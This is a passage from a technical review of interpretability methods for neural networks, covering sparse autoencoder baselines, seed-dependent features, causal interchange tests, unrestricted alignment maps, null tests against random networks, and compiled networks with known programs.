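The two baselines with restricted directions are less random than their names suggest, because their encoders were still free to learn. The encoder determines when a feature is active, and the interpretability and probing tests depend on that. The baseline with random activation patterns is a better null test for these scores. It scored 0.64 on probing, where chance is 0.50, and only about 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7 on interpretability. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept fairly well by luck.

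The nearly random directions can also contain a lot of learned information. A direction of length 1 that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its similarity with a true feature could therefore be about 0.6, while two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true direction almost certainly lies outside the range these features can reach, but this rules out only an exact match. When they raised the required similarity to 0.95, which still allows a learned component of 0.31, the probing score fell to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68.

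The editing test is uninformative in some of the comparisons. Its score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, even the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53. The baselines came close to those scores, but the trained autoencoders had done little better than an edit that does nothing.

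### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same network, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Any difference between the resulting dictionaries therefore comes from the extractor.

Researchers paired each feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible. They did this once using the encoder's weights and once using the decoder's directions, and counted a feature as shared only if both methods gave the same pair with a similarity of at least 0.7. Thirty per cent of features were shared for TopK autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, and 42 per cent for autoencoders with about 32,000 features trained on Pythia 160M.

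Unrelated directions in spaces this large almost never have a similarity of 0.7, so something in the activations must have led both autoencoders to the shared features. But the remaining features depended on the starting weights. Even with nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 per cent of one dictionary's features had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One was active for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. The closest feature in the other dictionary had a much vaguer explanation. Features may go unmatched for at least two reasons. The network may have more concepts than either dictionary can hold, so that each contains a different selection, or the two dictionaries may divide the same information in different ways, like the mixtures of size and brightness. Larger dictionaries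 shared a smaller proportion of their features, which is hard to reconcile with the first reason alone. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

Agreement also depends on the autoencoder's design. Autoencoders with the original penalty on activity were more stable than TopK autoencoders, and earlier studies of GPT-2 using smaller dictionaries of this kind found that over 90 per cent of features were shared. But a method can be stable without being accurate. For example, a parser that always returns right-branching trees is perfectly stable, even when those trees are wrong.

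Shared starting weights can also make features look more universal than they are. Another group matched features across neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 using a public collection of autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose learned that these autoencoders had all started from the same seed, and think the matches probably depended on this. Korznikov and colleagues observed that directions stay close to their starting points early in training, which makes this more plausible.

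### Whether the features or the scores are at fault

The strongest reply to the random-network results is that trained networks have richer features, which average scores hide. Heap and colleagues themselves found evidence for this when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained networks, while features in random networks remained concentrated on one or a few tokens. Some features in trained networks were active for many different tokens and still had good explanations, whereas widely spread features in random networks tended to have poor ones.

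Tests with a known answer can also distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues cite a study of networks trained on chess, in which autoencoders were considerably better at recovering meaningful structure from the trained networks than from random ones. They add that chess may not be comparable to language, where a single word can be a meaningful concept.

The random-network and frozen-autoencoder tests are therefore mainly evidence against the scores used to evaluate autoencoders. If a random network can produce an average interpretability score as high as a trained one's, a high average is not evidence that the autoencoder found learned concepts. The tests don't show that any particular feature is an artefact, and both groups of researchers say they are criticising how people evaluate autoencoders.

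The tests with planted features and different seeds are evidence against the features, or at least against treating a dictionary as the set of concepts the network uses. Three of the four designs missed more than 90 per cent of the planted features, and most of the features found in Llama depended on the seed. An individual feature can still be well supported if it is active for many different words with a common meaning and appears with several seeds, because it is then much harder to attribute to the input or the starting weights. The feature for "tasks" is poor evidence of learning even if it appears with every seed, because random networks have features like it. None of these studies reports how many features meet both conditions.

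## Whether causal tests single out one explanation

A program may fit a network's activations even though its steps come from the extraction method. The usual test is to change an internal state and check whether the output changes as the program predicts. Replacing attention heads with programs was one such test. A more detailed test checks each variable in a program against the network's internal states.

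### Swapping a state between two inputs

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. The experimenter runs the network on the source and records one internal state. They then run the network on the base, replacing that same state with the recorded one. They make the corresponding swap in the program and compare the network's output with the program's.

In the small XOR network with "either" and "both" units, copying the value of "both" from the source input 11 into the run on the base input 01 turns that unit on. The either-but-not-both formula then predicts that the output will fall from 1 to 0.

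The one-alone formula can't pass such tests on this network. If the base is 00, swapping in the value of "x alone" should give an output of 1 when the source is 10, and 0 when the source is 01. But the network's two units have the same values for both sources, so the swap can't give different outputs.

Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network and program give the same output. A unit that the network ignores can still score high, because many swaps should not change the output. With four possible inputs, there are 16 pairs of base and source, and swapping "both" should change the output in only five of them, so such a unit would score 69 per cent.

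### Counting the explanations of tiny networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether only one explanation passes. They trained networks on logic gates, and kept the networks small enough to search through the candidate explanations systematically. They used two strategies:

- Circuit first: Find a part of the network (a circuit) that gives the right answers with everything else deleted, then assign a logic gate to each of its neurons.
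- Algorithm first: List formulas for the task, then look for neurons that match their intermediate steps under interchange interventions.

One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR. It contained 85 circuits that always gave the correct answer. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 ways to assign the gates, which made 45,543 explanations in all. The algorithm-first search covered only two formulas and found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each formula.

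The first total is much larger partly because its test is weaker. Deleting the other neurons shows that a circuit is sufficient, but the gates assigned to its neurons only have to be consistent with their activations. The 159 matches are stronger evidence that causal tests leave several explanations possible.

Méloux and colleagues then varied the networks and their training.

| Change | Circuit-first explanations | Algorithm-first matches |
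|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 5 neurons per hidden layer | Median rose from 38 to 910,000 | Median rose from 8 to 3,700 |
| From 1 to 4 gates learned at once | Fell | Fell |
| Noise added to the training inputs | Mean rose from 107,000 to 285,000 | No significant change (9.86 and 9.89) |
| Some inputs more common in training | Rose | No significant change |
| Training continued to a very low error | No clear change | Slightly fewer formulas passed |

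Among the networks of different sizes, fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one algorithm-first match, and none had exactly one circuit-first explanation. The circuit-first counts are lower bounds, because the search skipped circuits that used most of the network. Random networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations, so multiple explanations can arise without training.

A larger network, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. This suggests that the number of circuits doesn't shrink to one in bigger networks, but the researchers did not use swaps to test any algorithms on this network.

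### Why several explanations pass

Some of the ambiguity comes from the extractor's language. In one XOR circuit, a neuron's activation has three levels, falling as more inputs are on. A cutoff near zero separates "both on" from the other cases, while a cutoff of 0.321 separates "neither on" from the others. The search allowed only two-valued variables, so it accepted both readings, and the circuit's 24 interpretations split evenly between them. A language with three-valued variables could describe the neuron as counting the inputs that are on, without a cutoff.

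Combinations of activations that never occur also create ambiguity. Suppose one neuron is off only when both inputs are on, and a second is on only when both inputs are off. No input can turn the first off while the second is on. Two gates that differ only for that combination therefore fit a later neuron's activations equally well, unless an experimenter forces the combination to occur.

The swaps can also be too limited. Suppose a layer has three units. Two of them, e₁ and e₂, are 1 when at least one input is on, and the third, c, is the number of inputs that are on. The network computes XOR by giving 1 when

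e₁ + e₂ − c ≥ 1.

If we match "either" with e₁ and count "both" as true when c is 2, the either-but-not-both formula correctly predicts the result of every single-variable swap. It does equally well with e₂ in place of e₁. But the formula with e₁ fails when the base is 01, the source is 00, and the experimenter swaps e₁ and c together. "Either" and "both" are then false, so the formula predicts 0, but the network computes 0 + 1 − 0 = 1.

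Méloux and colleagues define their score for one variable at a time, so it would miss this error. They list all the formulas that passed for another XOR network, where four of 56 candidates matched the neurons in a total of 12 ways. The four form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair differ only in which value of a neuron counts as true, a harmless difference in naming.

The difference between the pairs matters, and the list seems to contain a conflict. Under one match for the shortest formula, copying a certain neuron's value from input 01 into input 00 should turn the output on, but under a match for one of the longer formulas, the same swap should leave it off. The network can't do both, so a complete set of swaps, scored as the researchers define it, should have rejected one of these matches. The study therefore shows that many explanations can pass tests of this kind, though some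 of them might fail a more thorough test.

### Mappings without restrictions

So far, each variable has corresponded to particular neurons. Networks often spread information over many neurons, so researchers also use an alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into new coordinates without losing information. The experimenter swaps some of these coordinates, then converts the result back into activations. A method called distributed alignment search learns the map by adjusting it until the swaps have the effects that the program predicts.

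Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that these tests become uninformative if the map can be any reversible function. For any network and any algorithm for the task, some map makes every swap come out as the algorithm predicts, provided that five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one, as texts can.
- Every layer has a different state for each input.
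- From every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on the inputs producing only a few of a layer's possible states. The map can first give every input its own value in every coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the input, so it determines the value of every variable in the algorithm.

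A swap mixes coordinates from two inputs, which usually creates a combination that neither input produces. The map can still convert this combination into any unused activation, including one for which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The map is then, in effect, a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. It remains reversible because there are always enough unused activations to give each combination its own. The proof also handles swaps in several layers.

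This result does not apply to the small network with "either" and "both" units because its states for 01 and 10 are identical, which violates the second condition. But if the layer had a spare unit and the two states differed by even 0.001, an unrestricted map could make the one-alone formula pass. Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers with random weights almost always meet the second condition, if one ignores numerical rounding.

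The theorem resembles a claim the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1988, that an ordinary object such as a rock implements every finite state machine. He argued that we can label the physical states the object passes through with the successive states of any machine. David Chalmers replied that a real implementation must also behave correctly in circumstances that did not arise. Interchange interventions test for this, but the theorem shows that a network can pass these tests when the mapping is unrestricted. The theorem is narrower than Putnam's claim, since it applies only to systems that keep their inputs distinct and already give the right answers.

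### Aligning algorithms with random networks

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to learn from examples, so Sutter and colleagues trained some maps to find out. Their first task, the same one used in Geiger and colleagues' two circuits, was to decide whether two pairs of items both match or both differ. They used a network with three hidden layers and compared linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, with flexible non-linear maps.

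With linear maps, an algorithm that computes a verdict on each pair fitted the earlier layers much better than the third, which seemed to show where the network stored the verdicts. With non-linear maps, the same algorithm fitted all three layers almost perfectly, so the fit no longer indicated where the verdicts were stored. The most flexible map also scored over 80 per cent on a network with random weights.

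One algorithm, which copies the first item and then computes the answer in one step, aligned poorly with the network, scoring only about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the network did retain the first item but that the non-linear map was too small to use it. If so, the failure also reflected the extractor's limits.

The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The model reads a sentence such as "Ana and Ben found a coin, and Ben gave it to" and should continue with "Ana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named.

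Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm almost perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size, although none of the models could do the task. The theorem does not cover these models, because they break the fifth condition. The maps must have supplied the missing ability. They worked on new sentences, but their accuracy was low in a test where all the names were new, so they had apparently learned something about particular names.

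For the largest model, an eight-layer map gave near-perfect scores throughout training, while the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Simpler non-linear maps reached perfect scores as training continued. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

### What could justify a linear map

Allowing only linear maps blocks the proof, because they can't store a separate answer for every combination. But a researcher still needs a reason to think that the network's variables are linear. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some are not, such as days of the week arranged around a circle and numbers arranged along a helix. They find it natural to trust the linear map because its score follows the model's performance, but say that they can't justify this formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned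 part of the task too.

A better justification for using linear maps might be that the network's later layers typically begin by taking weighted sums of the activations, so a linear map tests for information in a form those layers can readily use. This supports trying linear maps first, but it doesn't rule out other forms, because several layers together can also use information arranged in a circle or a helix.

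One could also count the map's length as part of the explanation. A map that contains most of the answers would then rank below a simple one, even if both passed every swap. But the map's length, like a program's, would depend on the language used to write it. Tests on random networks and on new names identified the flexible maps here without measuring length.

A strict mapping doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. Méloux and colleagues matched variables directly to neurons, without rotation, and still found several matches for most networks.

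### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks share an explanation, without writing that explanation down. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list all those networks, so their method, called Congruity, samples some. It changes parts of each network that don't affect its behaviour on the task, to create variants that should have the same explanation. It then tests whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Two sets of activations are close if a linear map can turn each into the other with little error.

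Each round makes this comparison once from each network's side and counts how often the variant is at least as close. If s is the total count after n rounds, the score is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

When the networks share an explanation, each comparison should be equally likely to go either way, so s/n is about 1 and the score is near 1. When they don't, the variant should always be closer, so s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

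Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose algorithms they had chosen. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs in RASP, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks of varied sizes from each. Networks made from the same program scored high with each other. Networks made from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while sorting networks compared with counting networks averaged only 0.01.

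The method distinguished networks that solve the same task in different ways. But the correct answers in this test depend on causal tests, because the researchers trained the networks to respond to swaps as their programs predicted.

When GPT-2 and Pythia models were compared on the task of choosing the right name, scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. But the families also differ in design and training data, which could lower the score between them even if the algorithm were the same. Testing models from one family that use different algorithms, or models from different families that use the same one, would help separate these effects.

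A third experiment compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next token and naming a word's part of speech. The score over all tokens was 0.48. It was significantly higher for full stops, question marks and closing brackets, but not for articles or prepositions. Sun and Toneva suggest that predicting these punctuation marks depends mostly on grammar.

This method has no primitive set for programs and no measure of their length, so it avoids the most direct effects of a description language. Like natural latents, it lets us compare two models without first giving them a common vocabulary. But the researcher still chooses which changes produce a variant, and Sun and Toneva say that this choice determines the level of detail at which the method compares explanations. In the extreme case where a variant is identical to the original, it is always closer to the original than any other network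 is, so even two networks with the same algorithm would score 0.

They also prove that some level of detail has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise, any two networks with the same outputs count as equivalent, because a one-step program that gives the output describes both. Their other theorems relate the similarity of activations to the equivalence of explanations, but this relationship is weak when very different networks can implement the same explanation.

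### What is left to the prior

Once a researcher has fixed the mapping, causal tests can rule out a language's preferred formula even when no record of inputs and outputs could. In the or/but-not language, for example, the preferred formula is the one-alone formula. It was among the 52 of 56 formulas that failed the tests in the XOR network for which Méloux and colleagues list the results.

The prior still determines which mappings are allowed, how many values a variable can have and which candidates the researcher tests. If two programs pass every swap under the same mapping, the researcher again chooses between them by comparing their lengths. Méloux and colleagues point out that this choice may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. But it matters for the agent's ontology, because two programs can predict the same swap results while describing the network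 as using different variables.

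## Experiments that vary the network and the method separately

A causal test shows whether one explanation holds for one network, but not how different the explanation would have been with another network or extractor. To measure how much the network and the extractor each contribute, a researcher has to vary both in the same study and treat each explanation as an estimate with its own error.

### The dead salmon

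In a well-known neuroscience study, a standard analysis found brain activity in a dead fish. For *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it which emotion each person was feeling. A typical scan contains about 130,000 small blocks, or voxels, and the usual analysis tests each one separately. At a threshold of p < 0.001, chance alone should produce about 130 false positives. Without correcting for the number of tests, they found a cluster of "active" voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column. With the correction, they found none, even at looser thresholds.

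*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls any analysis a dead salmon if it returns an explanation for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. Some of its examples, like the original salmon result, come from running many tests without correcting for their number. In a BERT network with random weights, some summaries of the activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a correction for multiple tests should remove those correlations. A probe on the same network also did better than guessing, but the correction doesn't remove that result, because random layers preserve some information about the words.

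The remedy is to compare the result with randomised networks instead of with guessing. The researcher runs the same extractor on many of them and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. On sentiment, the test did not distinguish any layer of the trained BERT from the random copies, although every layer did much better than guessing. On parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies, though the other layers may still contain part-of-speech information.

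### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons* also proposes a general way to state what an extractor estimates. The researcher chooses a set of questions about the network (such as what it would output if a certain unit were on), a set of allowed explanations, and a measure of error. The best explanation e minimises

L(e) = average error of e's answers over the chosen questions.

An estimate of this kind can go wrong in four ways:

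- The result varies with the sample of data, the random seed or the settings.
- No allowed explanation answers the questions well.
- Several incompatible explanations answer them equally well.
- The measured quantity is not the one the claim is about, as when a researcher reports a successful probe as evidence that the network computes a concept.

More data helps mainly with the first. An extractor's primitive set helps to determine which explanations are allowed.

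In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) separately measure how the data and the method affect the results of circuit searches. They test the effect of the data by resampling the inputs 100 times and repeating the search, and the effect of the method by keeping the data fixed and changing settings such as how the search averages its scores. They compare two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in at least one.

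Small changes of either kind often produced very different circuits. In one task, GPT-2 small had to continue "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, and changing several settings at once produced many different circuits. Approximations in the search were only part of the reason, because a connection's causal effect varied greatly from one input to the next even when Méloux and colleagues calculated it exactly. They describe a circuit as "a compound effect of the estimation pipeline".

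These comparisons measure how much the extractor and the data matter for a given network. Measuring the network's contribution requires networks known to work differently.

### Networks with known programs

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a program in RASP, the language that D-RASP is based on, into the weights of a transformer. Researchers know the program before they run an extractor, so they can count the extractor's mistakes.

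Researchers can also check their tests on circuits compiled with Tracr. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested whether a circuit performs like the whole network, whether removing it removes all information about the task, and whether every connection in it is necessary. Two Tracr circuits passed all three tests. Of four circuits that researchers had discovered in ordinary transformers, one passed two tests, one passed one, and two passed none.

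Compiled networks are unusually easy to analyse, however. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most of their weights and activations are zero. They trained 86 more realistic transformers, 85 of them to implement programs compiled with Tracr. Training rewarded each network for meeting three requirements:

- It gives the right answers.
- Swapping an internal state between two inputs has the same effect as the corresponding swap in the compiled program.
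- Swapping a part that has no role in the program leaves the output unchanged.

Sun and Toneva used this technique to make their 600 networks. Without its third requirement, parts outside the intended program affected the answers. The technique produced weights that looked much more like those of ordinary networks. But when Gupta and colleagues set the outside parts to zero instead of swapping their values, some of those parts did affect the output. This may mean the "known" circuits are not entirely correct, although many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

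Gupta and colleagues then compared five ways of finding circuits on 16 of these networks. A method that intervenes on each connection beat one that uses gradients to learn which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison had found no clear difference between the two. The gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training continued until the networks passed every swap. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how the researchers made the networks.

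Compilers can also supply training data for an extractor. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs, compiled them, and trained a transformer to recover each program from its weights. On 1,000 new networks, 26 per cent of its outputs matched the original program exactly, and 73 per cent behaved the same way. Nearly half therefore had the right behaviour but different code. Some of these differences are harmless, such as taking the absolute value of a number that is never negative. Others could describe different steps, so the decompiler recovered the original procedure in somewhere between 26 and 73 per cent of cases.

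*Weight Oracles* (2026) describes a language model that learned to predict the outputs of small trained transformers from their weights. It reached 99.0 per cent accuracy on new networks, but only when its training broke the calculation into explicit steps. Predicting outputs in this way does not require a short program.

Language models can now also write networks with known designs. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the weights of a network that plays Breakout. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 then separately translated the weights into Python without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and both described the steps that Astra had planned when writing the weights.

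The programs extracted from weaker networks are better evidence that the result came from the weights. Two other language models had written Breakout networks that scored 14 and 1, compared with about 500 for Astra's. The extracted programs reproduced these networks' mistakes, whereas an extractor relying on its knowledge of Breakout would probably have returned a better strategy.

### Two limits of compiled networks

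When a network is compiled from RASP, an extractor that returns RASP programs already has the primitives it needs to describe the network. Its success therefore doesn't show how it would do on a network whose variables are hard to express in RASP. Gupta and colleagues' networks have more realistic weights, but nearly all of them still implement RASP programs. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by decompiling networks trained in the usual way, but then had no known program to check the results against.

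A decompiler trained on compiled networks also learns a prior over programs. If two programs compile to identical weights and one is three times as common in the training data, the decompiler's best guess is always the more common one, even when the researcher compiled the other. Thurnherr and Riesen chose functions according to how often they appeared in a collection of hand-written programs, and dropped programs that were too long or took too long to compile. The prior therefore reflects the habits of the people who wrote that collection and the limits of the compiler.

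This prior would probably matter more for an ordinary network, whose dense weights are very unlike the sparse weights in the training data. One could measure its influence by training two decompilers on different mixtures of programs and giving both the same network.

### A crossed design

In a crossed design, the researcher runs every extractor on every network. Suppose networks A and B give the same outputs, but only B computes XOR as an intermediate step. Extractor A has the primitives "and", "or" and "not", while extractor B also has "xor". The researcher runs each extractor many times on each network, using a different sample of data each time, and records how often the extracted program computes XOR as a step, whether with one primitive or several. The numbers in this table are invented.

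| | Extractor A | Extractor B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.325 |
| Network B | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.650 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.775 | |

Averaged over the two extractors, switching from network A to network B raises the share of programs in which XOR appears from 0.325 to 0.650, a network effect of 0.325. The extractor effect is 0.775 − 0.20 = 0.575, so switching extractors changes the result more than switching networks does.

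The interaction shows whether the network matters more with one extractor than with the other. Switching networks adds 0.30 with extractor A and 0.35 with extractor B, so the interaction is 0.05. If each share came from 200 independent runs, the standard error would be about 0.03 for the network and extractor effects and 0.05 for the interaction. The network and extractor effects would then be clearly different from zero, but the true interaction could easily be zero.

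Extractor B finds XOR in 95 per cent of programs for network B, which uses it, but also in 60 per cent of programs for network A, which doesn't. A researcher who had only network B and extractor B wouldn't see the second figure and might be too confident that the network uses XOR. Finding XOR with extractor B favours network B over network A by only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6 to 1. With extractor A the ratio is 0.35/0.05, or 7 to 1. Extractor A therefore gives much better evidence when it finds XOR, although it misses XOR in 65 per cent of its programs for network B.

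The effects also depend on which extractors and networks the researcher includes. Suppose extractor C has an "xor" primitive with a high cost, and finds XOR in 0.10 of programs for network A and 0.45 for network B. With C in place of extractor B, the network effect is still 0.325, but the extractor effect falls to 0.075. The network now seems to matter more, although neither network has changed. With the original extractors, replacing network A with a close relative of B that scores 0.30 and 0.90 would reduce the network effect to 0.05.

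The difference between 0.575 and 0.325 therefore does not show that extracted concepts in general come mostly from the extractor. Supporting that claim would require testing many networks and many extractors, drawn from groups the researcher has described. Repeating the runs on the same two networks only makes the estimate for those two more precise.

### Studies that come close

No study seems to have crossed networks that run different known programs with extractors that have different primitives and reported all three effects. The reversed-language test changed the parser, the features and the network one at a time. Gupta and colleagues ran every method on every network, but did so to rank the methods. Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026) had a similar aim in *CENDRe*, where they ran several concept extractors on networks trained with different data sets and seeds. They knew which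 patterns distinguished the classes in their artificial data, but had to assume that the networks relied on those patterns.

Goworek and colleagues come closer. They gave several language models the weights of networks trained to play four games and asked which game each network played. They then repeated the test with the weights shuffled. The table shows how often each language model named the right game.

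| Model reading the weights | Trained weights | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 of 12 | about chance |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 of 12 | about chance |
| Kimi-K3 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50 of 132 | 17 of 116 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (includes networks that draw shapes) | 11 of 28 | 4 of 14 |

Shuffling the weights lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points for Kimi, 23 for Qwen and 11 for DeepSeek. These differences suggest an interaction between network and reader, since some readers' answers depend much more on the network than others' do. Given shuffled game networks, DeepSeek answered "Pac-Man" seven times out of eight. Most of the counts are small. Shuffled weights are also a null test rather than a second working program, so the study doesn't show whether the readers could distinguish two procedures for the same game.

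Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, used the same reader, Claude Opus 5.5, on different networks. One network sorted photographs into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a popular data set whose standard order puts the vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9. Ahmed moved them to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude correctly grouped these four outputs, but it named the classes as if they were still in the standard order and misidentified all nine pairs of classes it interpreted. Ahmed ran this test only once, but it shows that a single answer can combine a grouping that came from the network with names that came from the reader's memory.

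### An order for the checks

A researcher with one network of interest and one extractor can still check a concept in stages. It makes sense to start with the tests that take fewer resources and save new interventions for last, because an intervention can't independently test an explanation that the researcher used it to choose.

The first experiment is a null test, which runs the whole extraction on random networks or shuffled labels. It detects concepts that the extractor produces even when the network has learned nothing. It doesn't detect cases where the extractor changes the form of something the network did learn, such as when a sparse autoencoder splits one variable with 50 values into 50 features.

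The next step is to change the primitives while keeping the network and the data. This exposes concepts that appear only because they were short to write in the first language, as with OR and XOR, but not any bias that the languages share. For example, Balogh varied the starting operators for events, but every version used the same hand-assigned relations. The number of concepts should also vary if the user sets it in advance. Holzapfel and colleagues argue that fixing it in advance biases the result. Their method bases the number on how well the clusters separate, but the user still has to choose how many small clusters it starts with.

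Changing the length measure is a separate check because it doesn't change which explanations the extractor can write. The researcher might give placeholders more weight or repeated symbols less. If the preferred explanation changes, as it did for the fragments 3 + a and 3 + (a × b), the first result depended on a near tie in length. This check misses explanations that the search never reaches under either measure, though a different search order may find some of them.

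A concept can pass all of these checks and still be wrong, so the fourth step is to run the extractor on networks with known programs. These should include two networks that produce the same outputs through different steps, and one whose program is awkward to write in the extractor's language. This step catches errors shared by every version of the extractor, but misses those that occur only in ordinary networks, whose weights and variables may be unlike those of the test networks.

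The last step is a held-out intervention. The researcher fixes the explanation, writes down what it predicts for interventions that played no part in choosing it, and then carries them out. *The Dead Salmons* gives an example in which this test rules out the smallest circuits. Two units, A and B, each copy the same binary input, and the output is 1 if either unit is on. A circuit containing only A or only B gives the right output for both input values, so a researcher who prefers small circuits would reject the one containing both units. But if the researcher forces A on when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both units correctly predicts the result of every such intervention.

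Interventions also need their own null test, since changing almost any feature may have some effect. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* describes a network that forecasts a measure of volatility from option prices. Five families of concepts recurred across autoencoders with different seeds. When the researchers changed individual features, only one family had a larger effect than randomly chosen features. That family, which describes how an option's strike price compares with the market price, had about 4.5 times the effect of the random features.

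A held-out intervention can show that an explanation fits the recorded data but describes the wrong steps. The researcher still can't distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions for every intervention tried. In the two-unit example, it was obvious which unit to force on, but in a large network a backup pathway may operate only in some contexts, and the researcher may not know where to look.
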